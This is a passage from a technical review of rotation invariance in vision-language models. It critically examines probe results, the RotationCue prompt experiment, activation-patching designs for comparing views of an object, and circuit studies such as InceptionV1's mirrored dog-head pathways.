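The pictures changed 37% of the answers and raised accuracy from 11.1% to between 22.2% and 24.7%. But nearly all of that gain came from the pairs at 0°, which are identical photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B both scored 22.2%, the same as a model that answered "0°" for identical photographs and "90°" for everything else, which would be right on two of the nine angles.

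When the models answered "90°", they were right 12.9% of the time. If they had given that answer for every turned pair, they would have been right 12.5% of the time. For turned pairs, their answers therefore contain almost no information about the exact angle.

### What the probes found at the encoder

The researchers trained linear probes on the same three open models, with no object appearing in both the training and test sets. For each pair of photographs, they averaged each photograph's patch vectors and gave the probe |f₁ − f₂|, the absolute difference between the two averages. The encoder processes each photograph separately, so this subtraction is the only comparison between them.

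The tasks have different numbers of options, so the researchers put the scores on a common scale:

adjusted score = 100 × (B − q) / (1 − q).

Here B is the share of correct answers, averaged over the classes, and q is the share expected by chance. A score of 30 on the question with the options small, medium and large corresponds to an accuracy of 53%. The table gives the range across the three models, with the encoder's scores averaged over layer 8, layer 16 and the last layer:

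| Task | Probe on the encoder | Probe on the last hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated or not | 98.0 to 98.6 | 100 |
| Small, medium or large | 28.0 to 30.2 | 15.4 to 31.5 |
| Exact angle | 15.0 to 20.1 | 13.0 to 15.7 |

The probes recovered less as the questions became more fine-grained. Shuffling the training labels brought the layer-8 scores for the size of the rotation below zero.

Zero is too low a baseline for judging whether a probe can read the size of a rotation. In one ninth of the pairs, the two photographs are identical, and these pairs count as "small". A probe that detected only these and labelled every other pair "medium" would get 108 of the 243 pairs right, for an adjusted score of 16.7. On the exact-angle question, a probe that detected identical photographs and gave the same angle for every other pair would score 12.5.

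At layer 8, the probes scored between 28.4 and 38.9 on the size of the turn, well above 16.7. The encoders therefore carry some information about how far the object has turned, not only whether it has turned. For exact angles, the scores are much closer to what identical photographs alone would explain.

The probe may also underestimate what the encoder contains. Suppose an encoder represents a mug's pose by the two numbers (cos θ, sin θ). A half-turn starting from 0° gives the absolute differences (2, 0), and a half-turn starting from 90° gives (0, 2). A quarter-turn starting from 0° gives (1, 1), which is halfway between them. A linear classifier that puts two points in one class must also put every point between them in that class, so it cannot label both half-turns "large" and the quarter-turn "medium", even though the two numbers fully specify the pose. A real encoder's vector has many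 more numbers, which may allow a linear classifier to separate the classes, but a low score still doesn't show that the angle is missing.

### Two readouts of the same vector

By the last hidden state, the language model has processed both photographs and the question, so the probe needs no subtraction. If h is this vector, then

model's scores = W_vocab h  
probe's scores = W_probe h.

W_vocab is the model's output matrix, and W_probe contains the weights the probe learned. Both readouts are linear and use the same activations. A gap between an encoder probe and the model's answer could arise in any layer between them, but here no layers remain in which information could be lost.

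The probe outperformed the models' answers on the size of the turn by 17.3 to 19.2 adjusted points, or about 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. On the exact angle, the two differed by at most 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to use coarse rotation information that has reached the answer stage.

The evidence for this is weaker for InternVL3.5-8B than for the two Qwen models. The InternVL3.5-8B probe scored 15.4, below the 16.7 available from recognising identical photographs, so it could outscore the model without any information about how far a rotated object has turned. The Qwen probes scored about 28 to 32, so those models' last hidden states probably contain some of that information.

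The probe's advantage could also come from the format of the question. The model has to answer with a letter, and the order of the options varies from question to question. If the probe's labels are the size classes themselves, as the paper's description suggests, the probe doesn't have to find the right letter. The last vector might then contain "large" in a form that W_probe can read, even if earlier layers never linked "large" to option B for that question. The error would be in those layers rather than in the final readout.

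The probe also learned from labelled OR-Bench pairs, while the models answered without examples. To partly address this, the researchers trained new probes on ALOI, another collection of turntable photographs, and tested them on OR-Bench. On the size of the turn, the new probes beat the answers of InternVL3.5-8B by 22.8 adjusted points, Qwen3-VL-8B by 11.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 3.7. The 3.7-point lead amounts to six more correct answers out of 243, which could easily be chance. On the 90° question, the new probes led by 8.0 to 26.5 points.

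For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is clearest on the easiest task, detecting whether the object had rotated. The probe was always correct when reading the last hidden state, but the model answered only 86% of these questions correctly. On the adjusted scale, the scores are 100 for the probe and 72 for the model, a larger gap than on the task of judging the size of the rotation.

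### Giving the decoded rotation back to the model

RotationCue uses information from the encoder to help the VLM answer. A small decoder takes the averaged patch vectors of the two photographs at layer 8 of the encoder. It predicts whether the photographs show the same object, whether the object has rotated and, if so, whether the turn is small, medium or large. RotationCue inserts these predictions into the prompt as three short lines of text, without changing the VLM's weights. Wang and colleagues trained one decoder per VLM on 1.2 million pairs from other collections of objects.

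The cue improved the scores of all three models on all eight tasks. These are their average accuracies, along with the results of three control conditions:

| Text added to the prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| Cue from a different example | 44.4 | 38.7 | 42.9 |
| Cue written by the VLM itself | 48.6 | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| RotationCue | 58.0 | 54.9 | 50.9 |
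| Correct cue | 65.3 | 63.6 | 59.6 |

A cue from the wrong example didn't help, so the gains of 7.9 to 12.6 points depend on the cue's content. The language models can evidently use a verbal description of the rotation.

The experiment doesn't show that the models had already computed that description, because the two photographs may be compared only in the decoder. The encoder never compares them, and the decoder has its own nonlinear layers and was trained on more than a million labelled pairs. The decoder also takes its vectors from early in the encoder, a quarter of the way through in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and later layers may discard some of the details it relies on. A cue from an unrelated vision system might help just as much if it were equally accurate. Running the same decoder on raw pixels or another encoder's vectors would show how much of the gains comes from the VLM's own representations,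 but Wang and colleagues don't report such a control.

Some of the gains may also come from the model doing little more than repeating the cue. With RotationCue, Qwen3-VL-8B identified the size of the turn correctly 66.7% of the time, while the decoder alone had scored 67.4% on a separate set of pairs. On the nine-way question, the model got 40.3% of the turned pairs right when the cue was correct, up from 19.4% without it. Ignoring the photographs and picking at random among the nonzero angles in the correct range would give about 37.5%.

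Ordinary fine-tuning provides better evidence that the information reaches the language model. The researchers trained the language side of Qwen3-VL-8B on 900,000 questions about rotation, leaving the encoder and connector frozen. The model's accuracy on the size of the turn rose from 40.7% to 85.2%, close to the human score of 88.9%. The best linear probe on its encoder had reached about 57%. The visual tokens must therefore contain far more information about the turn than the linear probes recovered.

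Fine-tuning may have taught the language model a comparison it did not make before, so this result doesn't show what the original model's later layers contained. The new skill was also narrow. Accuracy at detecting rotation fell from 99.6% to 89.9%, and the model became worse at choosing a named side of the object and at predicting how the object would look after a turn.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a possible reason why text helps. VLMs did much better with things that have names than with things that don't, although probes found enough visual information for both. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap, apparently because they could then match names instead of comparing the shapes visually. In matching tests, this shortcut would make a model accept any two mugs as the same one. Fine-tuning the models directly on matching worked even better and made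 them rely less on labels.

### Predicting a rotation the model has not seen

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also compares a model's internal state with its answer, but on a different task. The main part of its benchmark, RotOutBench, uses 342 strings of characters such as "b", "q", "6" and "9", which turn into other characters when upside down. The model sees an image of a string and has to say what the string would read if the image were rotated by 180°. For "6b", the correct answer is "q9".

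The model never sees the rotated image in this condition, so the task tests prediction rather than recognition of a rotated object. Full rotation invariance would be a handicap here too, because it would give "b" and "q" the same representation.

Qwen3.5-VL-9B read 96.2% of the strings correctly in the original images and the same share in the rotated ones. But it predicted only 2.3% of the rotated strings from the originals, and the best of the nine models predicted 6.1%. When the researchers typed the strings into the prompt instead of showing the images, Qwen3.5-VL-9B read all of them correctly but still predicted only 2.3% of the rotated strings, so poor vision cannot be the main cause of its wrong predictions.

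To look inside Qwen3.5-VL-9B, they recorded the hidden state at the answer position in every layer while it was predicting. They measured the cosine distance from this state to the state in three other conditions:

- reading the rotated image with the ordinary prompt
- reading the rotated image with a prompt saying that it had already been rotated
- predicting the rotated string from typed text.

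The state was closest to the condition that paired the rotated image with wording about rotation. Wang, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model partly approaches the state of reading the rotated string.

The prompt's wording may explain the similarity instead. The two conditions with the rotated image differ only in their prompts, so the prompt must be why one is closer than the other. Pairing the original image with the same wording about rotation would show whether the rotated content also matters. Without that control, the similarity may reflect only that the model received an image and a prompt about rotation in both cases.

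The researchers then applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix to each layer's hidden state, as though that layer were the last, to get a rough idea of which answer the model favours at each depth. They subtracted the original string's score from the rotated string's score. The difference was negative on average in the late layers, meaning that the model favoured the original string. There was no stage at which the rotated string kept a stable lead in most of the examples.

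This measure covers only two possible answers, and the models often gave neither. For "6b", the most common mistake among the printed examples was "b6", which reverses the order but leaves the characters upright. A model that applies half of the rule in this way isn't simply repeating the original string.

A probe would not easily show whether the model had computed the rotated string, because the first character of the correct answer is always the last character of the original turned upside down. A probe could learn to predict "q" from a hidden state that contains only the original "b". The researchers present their analysis as a case study of one model and don't claim that other VLMs work the same way.

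RotOutBench also has a test that is closer to matching, in which the models had to find the upside-down version of a picture among four candidates. All nine models scored between 18% and 26%, where chance is 25%, but the test had only 68 questions.

### When the model's answer beats the probe

OR-Bench has no probe between the encoder and the language model. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, filled this gap for other visual tasks. They trained linear probes on the average vector from the encoder, from the connector and from the language model's output, then compared them with the text of the answer. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the percentages of correct answers were as follows:

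| Task | Chance | Encoder | Connector | Language model | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | 6.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Breed of dog | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Number of objects | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Relative position of two objects | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

The connector made little difference to any of these scores. Most of the dog-breed information became unreadable in the language model, and even a probe on its output could not recover it. This differs from the failure OR-Bench reports, where a probe on the last vector did better than the model.

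The exception is relative position, which is whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. On this task, the model's answer was better than either of the earlier probes. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder had lost the spatial information and that the language model made up for some of the loss.

The encoder's output must have contained spatial information that the probe missed. LLaVA-1.5's language model receives the image only through the encoder and connector, yet the 13-billion-parameter version answered 74% of the questions correctly, while the probe on its encoder scored only 50.5%. Guessing from the text cannot explain that accuracy, because a language model without the image scored 25.6%.

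The probe's design suggests why. A picture of a dog to the left of a cat is also a picture of a cat to the right of a dog. The question specifies which object the model should describe, but the probe received only the image. If either object can be the subject, the probe can at best tell whether the objects are side by side or one above the other and then guess the direction, which would give 50%. Every encoder and connector probe in this test scored between 47% and 51%, except the one on InstructBLIP's connector, which scored 57%.

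Averaging the patch vectors also makes the task harder, because it mixes the dog's patches with the cat's. The shuffled-label control, which scored about 25%, could not have revealed either problem, because it can only show whether scores are too high.

### Tasks where the encoder does better

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, attribute VLMs' errors on visual tasks mainly to the language model. They compared VLMs with direct readouts of their encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and matching points between pictures. In the matching task, the model sees a marked point in one picture and must choose the corresponding point from four in another. The VLMs did much worse than their encoders and often scored close to chance.

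In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu and colleagues tested three possible explanations. They first checked whether visual information deteriorates on its way through the model, and found that probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder. Poor prompts were not the main problem either, since adding up to ten trained vectors to the prompt brought only small gains. When they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, training the language model helped most and most reduced its bias towards particular multiple-choice answers. As in OR-Bench, the models' answers partly resembled those they gave without an image.

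The two papers therefore reach different conclusions about whether encoders carry enough spatial information, but they measured different things. Depth and correspondence are properties of particular points, and a direct readout can use the vectors at those points. Relative position depends on two objects named in the question, and Chandhok and colleagues' probe had neither the question nor separate vectors for the objects. These limits of the probe probably explain most of the disagreement, since LLaVA-1.5's own answers show that its encoder carried more spatial information than the probe recovered. Repeating the test with the patch vectors of the two objects, in the order they appear in the question, would check this.

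A language model can also do some visual processing. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), researchers stopped patches from exchanging information in the last six layers of the encoder in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. This made almost no difference to what the language model could identify, but when they extended the block to the early layers, the language model could not fully make up for the loss. A weak probe result at the end of an encoder may therefore mean that the language model has yet to combine information from different patches, so it isn't enough to determine whether the complete VLM can recognise a rotated object.

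## Activation patching between views of the same object

Activation patching can show whether a VLM uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. The researcher copies an activation from one run into another, and the later layers finish the computation with the copy. If an activation from an inverted mug has the same effect on the later layers as the one from the upright mug, the two are interchangeable for the model, even if their cosine similarity is low.

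### Three runs and one score

Suppose a VLM sees a photograph of a mug and has to choose between "mug" and "bucket". Patching then takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model sees the upright photograph, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model answers the same question about a rotated copy.
3. In the patched run, the model sees the rotated copy again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the output of a single attention head at the last token, with the stored one from the clean run. The model recomputes everything that depends on it.

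The score for each run is the logit difference, here the logit for "mug" minus the logit for "bucket". The normalised effect of the patch is

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, 1.0 in the rotated run and 3.1 in the patched run, the effect is (3.1 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.70, meaning that the copied activation restored 70% of the logit difference lost to rotation. An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means that it restored the clean value. The effect is negative if the patch lowers the logit difference further, and greater than 1 if it raises it above the clean value.

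The logit difference can change even when the model's answer doesn't. In this example the difference is positive in all three runs, so the model answers "mug" every time. A model patched with an effect of 0.70 may also still give the wrong answer. With scores of 1.0, −4.0 and −0.5, for example, the effect is again 0.70, but the patched model answers "bucket". *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both a score of this form and a flip rate, the share of examples in which the patch changes the model's top answer. The same kind of fraction works for outputs other than words. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) measures how far a patch moves a robot's trajectory towards a reference trajectory.

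The formula is least reliable when rotation hardly changes the model's output. If the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, 3.9 in the rotated run and 4.2 after patching, the formula gives an effect of 3.0, although the patch moved the logit difference by only 0.3. The formula is therefore better suited to locating failures of invariance than to explaining successes.

### What researchers change between the runs

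Patching can only trace what differs between the clean and corrupted runs, so the choice of corruption determines what an experiment can find.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied cases in which a VLM reports an object that isn't in the image, using 1,000 questions about absent objects for each of five models. They added random noise to every visual token, with a standard deviation three times that of the tokens themselves, which reduced accuracy to chance. Then they restored one attention or MLP block at a time. In each model, between 26 and 48 blocks had clearly different effects when the model answered correctly and when it hallucinated. Scaling down the outputs of the blocks linked to hallucination reduced hallucinations by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

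Noise destroys an object's identity, angle, color and background together, so a block that restores the answer may carry information about any of them. To test rotation alone, the corrupted image must differ from the clean one only in rotation. *V-SEAM* (2025) comes closer to this by editing a particular attribute, object or relation in the image instead of adding noise.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes a similarly targeted experiment with color. The researchers gave the model an image of an object in its usual color, such as a yellow banana, and a recolored version, such as a blue one. They then copied activations at one layer from the yellow run into the blue run. Copying only the last token's activation left 90% to 98% of the answers unchanged, but copying the activations of all tokens switched 60% to 84% of the answers from the visible color to the usual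 one. Copying only the text tokens switched 0% to 2%. In the larger models, copying the image tokens alone had the full effect. At that layer, the information that decided the answer was evidently still in the image tokens, and later layers could move it to the last token again. An experiment with rotated images that patched only the last token at such a layer could therefore miss the effect.

Lietzow and colleagues kept the image fixed and changed the question. They showed models a recolored object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what color it was in the picture or what color a strawberry usually is. They then copied activations at the last token from each run into the other. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network, strongly affected which of the two colors the model answered with. Switching these heads off changed 68% to 96% of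 the answers about the usual color but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the visible one.

Lietzow and colleagues explain that patching tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behavior, while ablation (switching the component off) tests whether it is necessary. To adapt their experiment to rotation, one could show a model an inverted mug and ask either what the object is or how far it has been turned. This might reveal which attention heads determine whether the model names the object or reports its rotation, but it couldn't test invariance because the image would never change.

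In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) patched activations between images in models they had fine-tuned for counting. They used 5,184 pairs of images that showed different numbers of the same object, such as blue stars. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations of all the visual tokens with those from the other image. This almost always changed the answer in the early and middle layers but almost never in the last layers, because by then the answer depended on information that had already passed to the text tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the transition occurred around layers 18 to 22.

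Earlier work removed information instead of replacing it with information from another image. When Neo and colleagues replaced an object's visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average token, the effect depended strongly on how many neighbouring tokens they included. The table gives the percentage of initially correct responses that became wrong:

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description of the image | Yes/no question | Open question |
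|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Tokens with unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The last row is a test of whether a few background tokens store information about the whole image. Replacing them made little difference, so the model mostly used tokens in and around the object. Patching an object may also require copying a margin of tokens around it.

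Ablation can also be combined with a probe. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), which studies diagrams, describes an ablation at the positions where a probe reads a property most accurately. The ablation replaces the activations there with an average vector, and a control does the same at random positions to compare the damage. The same design with a pose probe could test whether a VLM relies on the angle that the probe recovers.

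### Repairing an error caused by rotation

A limited search found no published study that patches activations in a VLM between an upright view of an object and one that is rotated, resized or seen from another viewpoint. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) patches attention heads, but for rotations described in text. The closest study with images is the RotOutBench experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues, which compares hidden states between the original and rotated images but does not patch them. The two tests below are therefore proposals.

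The first test uses photographs in which a model names the object correctly when the image is upright but not when it is rotated. The researcher copies activations from the upright run into the rotated run, one location at a time, and looks for the locations where this corrects the answer.

Copying all the visual tokens at the input to the language model always gives an effect of exactly 1, because the model then receives the same input as for the upright photograph. Copying the last token's final vector also always gives 1, because that vector determines the logits. The useful results come from patches between these two points. If copying the visual tokens repairs the answer up to layer 15 but not after layer 20, the language model reads the relevant information from them mainly between those layers. If copying the output of three heads is enough to repair the answer, much of the rotation's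 effect on the answer passes through those heads.

A patch might correct the model's answer for reasons that have little to do with rotation, since an activation that strongly encodes "mug" will supply the answer directly. One control is to copy the activation from an upright photograph of a different mug. If this works equally well, the patch is probably supplying the category and not anything specific to the original mug.

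Copying in the opposite direction, from the rotated run into the upright one, tests whether a component's activation on the rotated image is enough to cause the error. The two directions can give different results. In the experiment on color, activations from the run about the visible color took effect at earlier layers than those from the run about the usual color.

The test could also cover matching. The clean run could be a pair of identical pictures, and the corrupted run the same pair with one picture rotated. The SERGE photographs would be a poor choice for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because it rejected most identical pairs and so would rarely have a correct clean run. The SERGE sketches look better, because the model accepted most identical pairs but few rotated ones. Both runs would have to use the same question, whereas SERGE used different questions for identical and rotated pairs.

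### Swapping in another view

The second test checks for invariance in cases the model gets right. The model sees an upright mug and chooses between "mug" and "stapler". The researcher replaces the activation at one place in the network with the activation from an inverted view of the same mug. In a control run, the replacement comes from an inverted stapler. Both replacements come from inverted objects, so any effect of the inversion itself is present in both runs.

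Suppose the logit difference in favor of "mug" is 4.0 before the swap, 3.6 with the activation from the inverted mug and −2.5 with the one from the stapler. The activation then carries information about the object that affects the answer, and the later layers can use it from either view of the mug. There are four possible outcomes:

| Same mug, another view | Different object | Likely explanation |
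|---|---|---|
| Answer holds | Answer changes | The activation carries identity in a form that works for both views |
| Answer holds | Answer holds | The later layers don't use this activation, or other components carry the same information |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | Identity is encoded differently in the two views, or the swap has disrupted the model |
| Answer changes | Answer holds | The activation affects the answer through the view, or the result is noise |

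The control is essential because a stable answer may only mean that the model no longer uses the activation. When Alghisi and colleagues replaced the visual tokens in the last layers with those from a picture containing a different number of objects, the model's count did not change. Swapping between two views of a mug at those layers would probably leave the answer unchanged too, whether or not the representation was invariant.

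*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) has the same ambiguity. It copied the image tokens' activations from layers 2–4 of PaliGemma-3B into layers 15–17 of the same run, near the end of the 18-layer language model. It then measured the change in the model's word probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero if they stay the same. The average was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 when text tokens were copied instead. The paper concludes that the image representations hardly change from layer to layer. But the late layers may make little use of the image tokens, in which case almost any replacement would have a small effect. Copying in image tokens from a different photograph would help to separate these explanations. The large effect for text tokens is unsurprising, because they include the token from which the model computes its answer.

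Replacing every visual token at the input to the language model is the same as showing the model the inverted photograph, so it reveals no more than a behavioural test. Smaller swaps, such as one visual token or the output of one head, can show where the two views become interchangeable. A good candidate for where the invariance arises is the earliest place where swapping in the other view of the mug leaves the answer unchanged but swapping in the stapler changes it.

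In the matching task, the model would see two pictures of mug A. The swap would replace the second picture's activations with activations from another view of mug A or from the same view of mug B. The answer should remain "the same" if the new activations come from mug A and become "different" if they come from mug B.

When the model is asked for the object's angle instead of its name, the expected results are reversed. Swapping in an activation from the inverted mug should change the reported angle from 0° to 180°, while one from an upright stapler should leave it at 0°. If the same swap preserves the name but changes the reported angle, the activation carries both a stable identity and a usable angle, as in the toy code (c, cos θ, sin θ).

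### Which patch goes where

In a recolored picture, every part of the object stays in the same patch, so copying an activation to the same position is safe. Rotation moves the parts. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into a 24 × 24 grid. If rows and columns run from 0 to 23, starting at the top left, a 90° clockwise turn sends the patch at (i, j) to

(j, 23 − i).

The rotation moves every patch on this grid. If the handle of the upright mug is at row 12, column 20, it moves to row 20, column 11, and position (12, 20) now shows what was at (3, 12), perhaps a piece of the rim. Copying the activation at (12, 20) from the upright run into the rotated run therefore replaces that piece of rim with a handle. The rotated mug's own handle is still at (20, 11), so the patched run has two handles and a gap in the rim.

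Copying from (12, 20) to (20, 11) puts the handle in the right place but doesn't make the two activations equivalent. The patch's contents are rotated by 90 degrees, which changes the encoder's vector at least in the early layers. The vector may also contain information about its old position. CLIP's encoder adds a learned position vector to each patch before the first layer, and this is copied along with the rest. The encoder in Qwen2.5-VL instead applies the row and column when attention compares two patches, so a copied vector gets the coordinates of its new position, but earlier layers may already have added information about the old one.

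The language model adds another mismatch because it processes the visual tokens row by row. The token at (12, 20) can draw only on the 308 visual tokens before it, while the token at (20, 11) can draw on 491. After the first few layers, the copied activation therefore reflects a different portion of the image than the activation it replaces.

Other transformations are harder to align:

- After a turn of 30°, each patch overlaps several of the original ones. Averaging their vectors may give a vector that no real patch would produce.
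- A mug that covers 16 × 16 patches covers only 8 × 8 at half the size. Each patch on the small mug corresponds to four on the large one, and it contains less detail.
- After a change of viewpoint, only surfaces visible in both pictures have a counterpart. A half-turn about the vertical axis may leave almost none.

Variable image resolution can change the number of tokens too. In Gopinath and colleagues' experiments, the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced 392 patch vectors for some sets of images and 648 for others. The images were 200 or 250 pixels wide and the model received two at a time, so these totals fit grids of 14 × 14 and 18 × 18 patches per image. Activations can't be copied one-to-one between the two grids. Other models cut large images into tiles. InternVL3.5 uses tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, so a mug could lie within one tile at one size and cross a border at another. Shrinking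 the object on a canvas of fixed size, as Qiu and colleagues did in SERGE, keeps the number of tokens constant, but four patches must still be matched to one.

One solution is to copy a whole region. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem with scatter plots whose points lay in different places. They copied encoder activations by position, including every patch that contained a point in either plot, which inserted the new points and erased the old ones. Copying at the first layer changed the answer to the one for the other plot in 100% of cases, across three VLMs and five tasks. They note that this result is guaranteed, because copying before any attention amounts to replacing the image.

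In deeper layers, copying only the patches with points became less effective, and copying the whole layer worked better than copying either those patches or the rest. Tartaglini and colleagues infer that information about the points spreads to other patches as the encoder processes the image. A mug on a plain background could be patched similarly, by copying every position that the mug covers in either view. At the start of the encoder, this would replace all the information about the mug, but in deeper layers the surrounding patches would still contain traces of the rotated mug. In an ordinary photograph the background rotates as well, so every position would have to be copied.

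A second solution is to correct the upright activations for the rotation before copying them, with a learned map like the ones that Lenc and Vedaldi fitted to AlexNet. The researcher would have to train the map on other objects. Otherwise the map could learn the right answer for each mug and supply an invariance that the model lacks.

Copying activations at the last token requires no alignment between the two views, because every run has one last token regardless of image size. This makes it the simplest option for changes of viewpoint. But it only tests what happens after visual information has begun to reach that token in the language model, so it cannot show how the encoder processes the two views.

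### Feature substitution tests the regressor

Gopinath and colleagues copied values between rotated views to find out how many of the encoder's features carried the angle that their regressors had recovered, not to see how a VLM would answer. They took the vector for a picture rotated by 9° as an anchor and copied its values, location by location, into the vectors for other angles. They then counted how many values they had to replace before the regressors predicted 9°.

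They tried three orders: features with the largest regression weights first, features that differed most between the two vectors first, and random order. Replacing by weight was fastest, but it still took a great many replacements:

| Model | Values in the full vector | Minimum number replaced |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | about 3.4 million | 540,000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 500,000 or 830,000 | 128,000 |
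| LLaVA-1.5 | 590,000 | 20,000 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 1.8 or 2.9 million | 16,000 |

They conclude that the encoders spread orientation over tens of thousands of features, and suggest this may be why the language models struggle to use it.

The regressors might produce this result even if the information were concentrated, because ridge regression penalizes squared weights. Suppose two features are always equal and either could predict the sine of the angle alone. Putting a weight of 1 on one feature gives a penalty of 1, but putting 0.5 on each gives a penalty of only 0.5. Ridge regression therefore splits the weight between them, and fully changing the regressor's prediction requires replacing both. With hundreds of thousands of correlated features, ridge regression will spread the weights very widely.

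The three orders may also exaggerate the numbers needed. Replacing feature k changes a linear prediction by

wₖ(aₖ − xₖ),

where wₖ is its weight, aₖ is the anchor's value and xₖ is the original value. The fastest order would rank features by this product, but Gopinath and colleagues ranked them by the weight or the difference alone.

The experiment therefore shows how the regressors use the encoder's output, but the language model may use it differently. Testing the language model would require passing the mixed vectors through the connector and comparing logits to see whether the VLM's output moved towards 9°. The answers alone would be too coarse a measure. On 180 rotated pictures of a dog, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90°" 149 times and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 142 times, so a patch might raise the logit for "9°" considerably without changing the answer.

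Patching could also help interpret the hidden states that Wang, Liu and colleagues compared in Qwen3.5-VL-9B. The model paid less attention to the visual tokens when it had to predict how a string would read upside down than when it only had to read it. To test whether the hidden state during prediction contains the rotated string, a researcher could copy that state into a run in which the model reads an unrelated string. If the original image shows "6b", an answer of "q9" would be evidence that the state contains the rotated string, while "6b" would suggest that it still contains the original.

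### Hybrid activations

A patched run can contain a combination of activations that no real image would produce, such as one representing a mug with two handles. The later layers were not trained on such combinations, so a change in the answer may come from general disruption rather than from the information in the copied activation.

Researchers can reduce this risk by copying realistic activations. Visual tokens usually have much larger vectors than text tokens, and a vector of the wrong size might itself cause errors, so Neo and colleagues replaced object tokens with an average visual token. Lietzow and colleagues cite earlier methodological work that recommends corrupted inputs similar to those the model normally receives. A rotated photograph meets this standard better than heavy noise. Even so, patching may combine two realistic activations that would not normally occur together.

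The different-object control addresses this remaining problem. Patching a stapler's activation into the mug run creates a hybrid at least as unnatural as patching in another view of the mug. General disruption might make the answer random, but it is unlikely to change it specifically to "stapler". If the stapler's activation changes the answer to "stapler" while the other view of the mug preserves "mug", disruption is a poor explanation for either result.

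The control doesn't help when both swaps produce nonsense, or when an upright activation fails to repair an error. The activation may be irrelevant, or it may contain the right information but be incompatible with the rotated activations around it, so failures are weaker evidence than successes. A partial check is to copy activations between two upright photographs of the same mug, with the mug in slightly different places. If even this disrupts the answer, the copying method is at fault and the experiment can't test the effect of rotation.

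### Backup components

Several components may carry the same information, and some may take over when others fail. In the swap test, replacing one head's output might then leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally relies on that head, which would make the head look unused.

In a repair test, duplication instead makes the components look more important than they are. Suppose restoring any one of three heads raises the logit difference from 1.0 to 3.1, a normalized effect of 0.70, but restoring all three raises it only to the clean score of 4.0. The individual effects add up to 2.1, while the joint effect is 1.0. Reporting only the individual effects would suggest that the heads contribute independently.

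Liu and colleagues made this comparison in their study of hallucination, dividing the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the individual effects. Across five models, two groups of components and two kinds of answer, the ratio averaged 0.32 and ranged from 0.07 to 0.69. They interpret the low ratios as strong redundancy.

Cancellation could explain some of this. If one component raises the logit difference by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the joint effect and the ratio are both 0, although neither component duplicates the other. Their data contain such opposing effects. When the models answered correctly, 17% to 39% of the individual effects in the group that normally supports correct answers were not positive. The ratio therefore doesn't measure redundancy alone, but it does show that individual effects poorly predict a group's joint effect.

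The usual reply to this objection is to intervene on groups of components as well as single ones. Lietzow and colleagues did this when they switched off heads to see whether the effect came from individual heads or from many acting together. A test of invariance could start by swapping in a different object's activations at a single head, then at progressively larger groups, until the answer changes. The researcher could then swap in the same group's activations from another view of the original mug. If a different object's activations in that group don't change the answer, a stable answer under the change of view isn't evidence of invariance.

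## Circuits and features that could carry invariance

Patching can show that a VLM treats two views of a mug alike from some layer onwards, but not how it comes to do so. A circuit analysis tries to explain how by identifying the components involved, such as particular neurons or attention heads, and tracing how information passes between them. It also needs evidence that removing or restoring these components changes the network's behavior as the explanation predicts. Many published analyses complete only some of these steps.

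All the studies below that rotate or mirror images used vision-only networks. The two circuit studies of complete VLMs deal with counting and turns described in words, so neither explains how a VLM recognises a pictured object from another angle.

### Dog heads facing left and right

The best-known circuit for invariance is in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes neurons that respond to dog heads whichever way the head faces, and traces their inputs back through the weights. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. Both then excite the same neurons in a later layer. The paper calls this pattern "unioning over cases".

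A simplified version needs only three units. Let l and r measure how well the image matches a left-facing and a right-facing head. Then

L = ReLU(l − r)  
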